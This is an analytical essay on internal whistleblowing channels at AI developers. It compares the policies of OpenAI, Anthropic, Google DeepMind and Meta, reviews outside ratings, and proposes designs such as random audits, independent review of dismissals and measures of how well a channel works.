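Compensation may also be too small to deter the employer. Paying the engineer $1.15 million would be a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue, and SB 53's fines don't apply to retaliation. Gitau and colleagues propose federal fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue, or up to $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue. Johnson and colleagues found that laws against retaliation reduced workplace injuries more where penalties were larger, which supports the general idea. A fine of the size Gitau and colleagues propose could lower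 *q* for every employee, including those without the time or money to sue.

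## How should an AI developer build and judge its reporting channel?

A court can compensate an employee only after her employer has punished her, but an AI developer can act earlier by running an internal reporting channel that conceals who made each report and leads to action. Most insiders report within their own company first, so the design of this channel may affect more reports than any statute does.

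### What the companies' policies provide

OpenAI opened an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who works for the company. They can report to a manager, compliance, human resources, legal, security investigators or the hotline. The compliance team can exchange messages with an anonymous source, and OpenAI states that it has no access to metadata that would identify the person.

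OpenAI's policy treats misconduct reports differently from AI safety concerns. Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, or endangering people in the workplace. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, then checks for conflicts of interest, assigns an investigator and gives an update within 30 days. An AI safety concern is a good-faith worry that the company's technology could harm someone. The compliance team discusses it with experts and may refer it to senior leadership or a board committee. This review, which OpenAI states is not a formal investigation, is meant to establish whether "the right decision makers" had enough information. OpenAI promises to tell the source when the review ends but sets no deadline for it.

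This process might not have helped the two employees who warned executives about monitoring before the Hugging Face breach. The compliance team could have found that the right people had considered the warning and closed the review without deciding whether the monitoring was adequate. Someone who believes a colleague intentionally broke a safety policy would do better to report it as misconduct, which can lead to an investigation.

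Anthropic's public whistleblowing policy covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous AI capabilities. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. A separate policy on other misconduct isn't public. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also describes an emergency alert system and a forum where staff can suggest safety improvements.

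Google DeepMind and Meta haven't published full whistleblowing policies. Outsiders know about their rules mainly from codes of conduct and from surveys by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers on safety.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Full policy | Policy on breaches of its scaling rules | Google's code of conduct | Code of conduct |
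| Recipients of AI safety reports | Compliance team, or ordinary business channels | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president | Several, including the board and an outside party | Governance staff, Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk (planned) |
| Anonymous reports | Yes, with two-way messages | Yes, with two-way messages | Yes | Yes |
| Deadlines for feedback | Two business days and 30 days, for misconduct | None found | Seven, 30 and 90 days, apparently | None found |
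| Appeal | None described | None found | Partial | None found |

All four prohibit retaliation and protect people who report in good faith but turn out to be wrong. OpenAI defines good faith as a reasonable belief and says retaliation doesn't include "honest feedback or performance management". That exception is necessary, but a manager could also use it to disguise retaliation.

The surveys are of little help in judging whether investigators are independent of management. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all chose the most favourable answer available, which was that their investigators can examine senior managers and hire outside experts without approval. There is no public evidence of whether any of them has used this power.

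The companies differ more on disclosure outside the firm. Anthropic told the institute that its agreements contain no clauses that could deter people from disclosing AI risks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind said theirs restrict only public disclosure. OpenAI lets staff go to any government authority without telling the company first, but staff still may not reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures (OpenAI, 2026).

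### How outsiders rate the policies

AIWI compared OpenAI's earlier, three-page policy with the EU directive and principles from the anti-corruption group Transparency International. Whistleblowing scholars and lawyers reviewed its analysis. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) finds that the new 13-page version at least partly addresses eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, and calls it the most comprehensive policy at any leading AI company. AIWI still found no way to appeal, no clear separation from executives and no sign that OpenAI measures how well the channel works. The policy also omits some duties under California's SB 53, such as monthly updates to the person who reported the concern, though OpenAI may carry them out anyway.

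The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses 29 criteria drawn from the EU directive, an international standard for whistleblowing systems, and guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce, with some additions specific to AI. The institute scores each criterion from 0 to 10 and gives a 0 if it finds no information.

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
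| Channels and coverage | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigation | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Measurement, training and audits of the system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AI safety provisions | 10 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Average | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

The differences between the top three companies are too small to matter. The institute gave OpenAI 0 on two-way anonymous reporting, although OpenAI's policy offers it, and full marks would raise the company's average to about 5.6. Google DeepMind got 0 on acknowledging reports within seven days, although it appears to have said it had such a deadline in an earlier survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025).

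The two assessments also disagree about complaints against senior executives. The institute gave OpenAI full marks for having a separate channel for such complaints, while AIWI found no separate process in the policy. In the survey, OpenAI said that staff could report to a board member or committee, but its policy doesn't list the board as a recipient. An employee who has read only the policy might not know about this option.

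A high score may not make employees more willing to report. The institute gives points for listing forbidden reprisals with examples, but Wainberg and Perreault found in an experiment that explicit assurances against retaliation could backfire. A company's conduct can also contradict its policy. Meta scored 4.7, but it obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that stops Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach.

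In July 2026, the institute gave OpenAI a score of 0 for protecting people who report AI risks to outside safety bodies. That low score looks more important in hindsight, because OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn, and at least two of them said the company had objected to their contacts with such bodies.

### Who should receive a report?

A report shouldn't go only to the person whose decision it questions. Meta plans to send all reports about catastrophic AI risk to recipients including its Chief AI Officer, who may have approved the release that worries the employee. OpenAI's compliance team is further from these decisions, but AIWI couldn't tell how independent the team is.

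AIWI quotes advice from the National Whistleblower Center, an American support group, to generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by company lawyers, whose duty is to the company. AIWI also reports that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the Securities and Exchange Commission involved people who had first reported internally. But about 75% of successful whistleblowers at the commission in 2021 had also reported internally first, so most retaliation cases would involve internal reports even if reporting internally were no more dangerous. If the two percentages described the same group, people who reported internally would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as the rest, but the groups differ, so the true ratio is unknown.

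A company could keep compliance staff as the main recipients and automatically send a copy of every serious safety report to a board member or outside lawyer whom executives can't dismiss. That would make reports harder to suppress, but one more person would see confidential material. To limit this exposure, the second recipient could get a summary without technical details and ask for more if necessary.

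The recipient also has to understand the report. Debevoise recommends investigators with AI expertise or access to consultants who have it. In a specialised field, an internal expert may well be a close colleague of the source or the accused, so an outside expert bound by a confidentiality agreement would be safer for a serious case.

### Who can learn the source?

Before contacting anyone else about a report, the compliance team should ask the source which details could identify her and, if possible, find the same facts in company records. Two-way messages let the team ask her even when it doesn't know who she is.

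Debevoise advises investigators who know the source's name not to share it. OpenAI promises to seek the source's consent before revealing her identity beyond authorised staff, but only in the part of its policy that applies to the European Union. It could extend that promise to everyone with little difficulty, with exceptions where the law requires disclosure.

OpenAI's security investigators are among the people who can receive reports. They may also investigate leaks, since the policy counts unauthorised disclosure and the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct. An employee who has discussed a danger with an outside researcher may avoid the hotline if she thinks her report could start a leak investigation. A rule against using hotline messages to investigate leaks would help, though it would need an exception for serious security threats.

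### What should start an inquiry?

A company should need very little evidence to start checking a report. Suppose a flaw in a model would cause $100 million of damage after release, and a $20,000 check would catch it. The check is worthwhile if there is more than a 0.02% chance that the report is right. Debevoise advises companies to take even vague or inflammatory complaints seriously, and two-way messaging lets investigators ask for missing details. The company shouldn't wait for a second report, because the first may come from the only person who can warn it.

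An inquiry can expose the source, and garbling reduces this risk. Suppose the manager of a twelve-person team that tests models before release has falsified a result, and two members noticed. If auditors come only after reports, the manager knows when they arrive that someone reported, and has a one-in-two chance of guessing who.

Now suppose the company also audits the team at random. How much this helps depends on how often teams make reports. The median organisation received 1.65 reports per 100 employees in 2025, according to NAVEX's *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Executive Summary and Regional Data Highlights* (2026). NAVEX sells reporting systems. Its database covers 4,052 organisations and 2.37 million reports, according to *Whistleblowing* (2026), a summary of the findings. At that median rate, a team of twelve would make one report every five years, or have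 about a 5% chance of making one in any quarter. Reports about AI safety alone would probably be rarer.

A manager who has falsified a test has more reason to expect a report. Under the table's assumptions, he puts the chance of one at 30% a quarter, and the company audits after every report.

| Chance of a random audit each quarter, if nobody reports | Average random audits a year | Chance that an audit followed a report, to an outsider | Chance that an audit followed a report, to the guilty manager |
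|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 0.4 | 34% | 81% |
| 25% | 1 | 17% | 63% |
| 50% | 2 | 10% | 46% |

With one random audit a year on average, the guilty manager's chance of picking the source falls from 50% to about 32%. This gives the source some protection, but less than one might expect from the outsider's 17%, and it may not be enough if the manager can retaliate easily.

The details of the schedule matter too:

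- The company should draw the dates by lot. If planned audits always take place in January, one in May must have followed a report.
- Random audits should be more frequent before releases, when employees are most likely to raise concerns. Otherwise an audit in the week before a release would itself be a clue.
- Auditors should check the same records every time.

If a problem can safely wait, auditors can deal with it at the next random audit, whose date reveals nothing about the report. Waiting would be unacceptable if the company plans to release the model next week.

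### Time, secrecy and fairness to the accused

If each audit takes two days from every member of a 12-person team, one random audit a year uses 24 working days, or just under 1% of the team's time. Delaying a release could hurt the company much more than losing those days. A company in a close race with competitors would be tempted to cancel an audit before an important launch, which is when reports are most likely and the source most needs random audits to help conceal them. The board, not the product team, should therefore decide whether to postpone an audit.

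Audits also let more people see sensitive information, such as a model's design or methods for getting around its safeguards. Using a small permanent group of auditors would limit this better than hiring different consultants each time. The auditors could often examine records on the company's own systems without taking copies.

If everyone knows that audits are routine, being audited shouldn't damage an innocent manager's reputation. The company should also not record in personnel files that an audit took place.

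An accused manager should be able to answer the evidence before the company punishes him, but that evidence may reveal the source. An audit can reduce this risk if it turns up independent evidence. For example, if test logs contradict a published result, the company can show the manager the logs without mentioning the report. If the source's account is the only evidence, the company should ask for her consent before using it. If she refuses, the company may have to limit itself to closer monitoring or better record-keeping.

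### Who should review a dismissal?

According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the three researchers OpenAI dismissed called its reasons pretexts, which the company denied. An independent reviewer could help colleagues judge such a dispute. Koch, who co-leads AIWI, argued that the dismissals showed the risks of letting AI companies police themselves.

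After unexplained dismissals, the hypothetical engineer at an AI developer raised her estimate of the chance that the company punishes reports from 25% to 50%. Suppose a reviewer then finds the dismissals justified. If she expects such a finding 90% of the time at a company that doesn't punish reports and 30% of the time at one that does, her estimate falls back to 25%. But if executives choose the reviewer, she might expect the finding 80% of the time even at a company that punishes reports. Her estimate then falls only to 47%, and she will report only if she values action at about $1.3 million or more, up from $800,000 before the dismissals.

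Debevoise advises companies to consider involving lawyers before they dismiss someone who has raised a concern or revoke that person's access to company systems. It adds that outside lawyers can bring some independence and strengthen the company's claim to keep the investigation confidential. AIWI worries that this confidentiality could deprive the employee of evidence she needs to prove retaliation. A lawyer hired to defend the company is therefore a poor choice of independent reviewer.

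The reviewer could instead report to a board committee, see all the evidence and publish a short finding that reveals no secrets. The company should send the reviewer every proposed dismissal of safety staff. If it sent only proposed dismissals of known whistleblowers, people who had reported anonymously would have to identify themselves to get a review. If someone seems likely to steal secrets, the company could restrict their access and keep paying them until the review ends.

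### Is a channel with more reports better?

Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch provide the main evidence on report volume in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*. They used anonymised NAVEX records from about 5,000 public companies between 2004 and 2017, according to Welch in Security Magazine. Companies with more internal reports were more profitable, faced fewer material lawsuits and paid less to settle them.

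If the number of reports mainly reflected the amount of wrongdoing, companies with more reports should have faced more lawsuits. They did not, so the study is good evidence against treating a high count as a bad sign. In slides on the research, Welch (2021) calls the number of reports, adjusted for company size, a good starting point for judging compliance, and warns against discounting secondhand reports.

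Welch goes further and says companies that actively use these systems can deal with problems before they lead to lawsuits and fines. This is plausible, but the correlation doesn't prove it. Suppose well-run companies receive three reports per 100 employees and face two lawsuits a year, while badly run ones receive one report per 100 employees and face four lawsuits. Companies with more reports would have fewer lawsuits even if hotlines prevented no lawsuits, because good managers both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits. Profitable companies may also have more money to spend on hotlines. NAVEX Global (2018), which has a commercial interest in the results, correctly described them as correlations in its press release about the study.

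Lawsuits are also a poor measure of how well an AI developer's reporting channel works. Releasing a dangerous model might break no law and harm no one for years, so a hotline that prevented the release would not reduce the company's lawsuits during that time.

### Measures that belong together

Compare two hypothetical channels at companies of the same size, where each investigation costs $5,000:

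| | Channel A | Channel B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 4 | 30 |
| Upheld | 3 | 12 |
| Merit rate | 75% | 40% |
| Cost of investigations | $20,000 | $150,000 |
| Serious problems found, if each company has 15 | 20% | 80% |

Channel A has the higher merit rate but misses most of the problems. Channel B finds nine more problems than A, at an extra cost of about $14,400 each, which is cheap if they concern dangerous models. But if B's company has 60 serious problems instead of 15, B finds only 20% of them, the same share as A. The company therefore also needs anonymous surveys to estimate how many problems exist.

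Besides asking about problems, a survey should ask whether people know about the channel and trust it. AIWI has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their company's policy. The Future of Life Institute's standard is that at least 70% of staff should agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. In a team of twelve, one person's answer could decide the result, since eight people agreeing would miss the target and nine would meet it. A company should therefore combine the answers of several teams, which also makes it harder to identify anyone. Even then, 70% is a low standard, because a safety department of 300 people could meet it with 90 of them afraid to speak.

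A reporting channel needs to be fast because a correct decision can come too late. In NAVEX data, the median time to close complaints about workplace civility rose from 19 to 31 days. A month may be acceptable for a dispute between colleagues, but it is too long for a warning about a model due for release in two weeks. An AI developer should measure the time from a report to a decision about the danger, and count how many decisions came after the release. It should include open cases, because leaving out the slowest ones makes the channel look faster than it is.

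The best test of whether a reporting channel protects people is what happens to them after they report. OpenAI may contect them 30 to 45 days after an investigation closes, but only for certain concerns, such as harassment or retaliation. The Future of Life Institute looks for at least 12 months of monitoring, and every company scored 0 on this measure. A year is more sensible, because a manager could wait until the next pay review to punish someone.

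The company could compare whistleblowers' pay, promotions and departures with those of colleagues in similar jobs, as Dey and colleagues did for False Claims Act whistleblowers. With only a few whistleblowers, a gap could be due to chance. If 10% of colleagues leave within a year, there is about a 13% chance that at least four of 20 whistleblowers will leave too, even if reporting made no difference. The company should therefore combine several years of data and look closely at individual cases. It can't track anonymous sources this way, but the hotline provider could send them a questionnaire through the same private inbox.

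Anthropic has promised to monitor compliance with its policy and to use internal and external reviews. AIWI wants companies to publish figures on how staff use their channels and what happens afterward. Outsiders could then check those figures, but companies would need to combine small categories so that a single report didn't identify its source. They also shouldn't reward managers for receiving few reports or for having a high share of reports found to have merit, because managers can improve both figures by discouraging people from reporting.

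### What evidence there is from other industries

No published study has tested any of these designs at an AI developer. The support for them comes from elsewhere or from reasoning:

| Recommendation | Evidence | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits as well as audits after reports | A theoretical model and one suggestive case | British accounting oversight |
| Surveys that hide individual answers | A field experiment | A clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh |
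| Treating many reports as a possible good sign | Correlations | Public companies in many industries |
| Comparing whistleblowers' careers with colleagues' | A method used in research, not a tested policy | False Claims Act suits |
| A second recipient outside management | Reasoning about conflicts of interest | No direct test |
| Independent review of dismissals | Reasoning about what colleagues infer | No direct test |

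An AI developer could test random audits by introducing them in half of its teams first. Report counts would measure the effect slowly. If each half had 20 teams of twelve, NAVEX's median rate would mean about four reports a year per half, so even a doubling to eight could easily be chance. The developer would learn sooner whether staff in the audited teams had become more willing to report by surveying all 480 people anonymously before and after the change.
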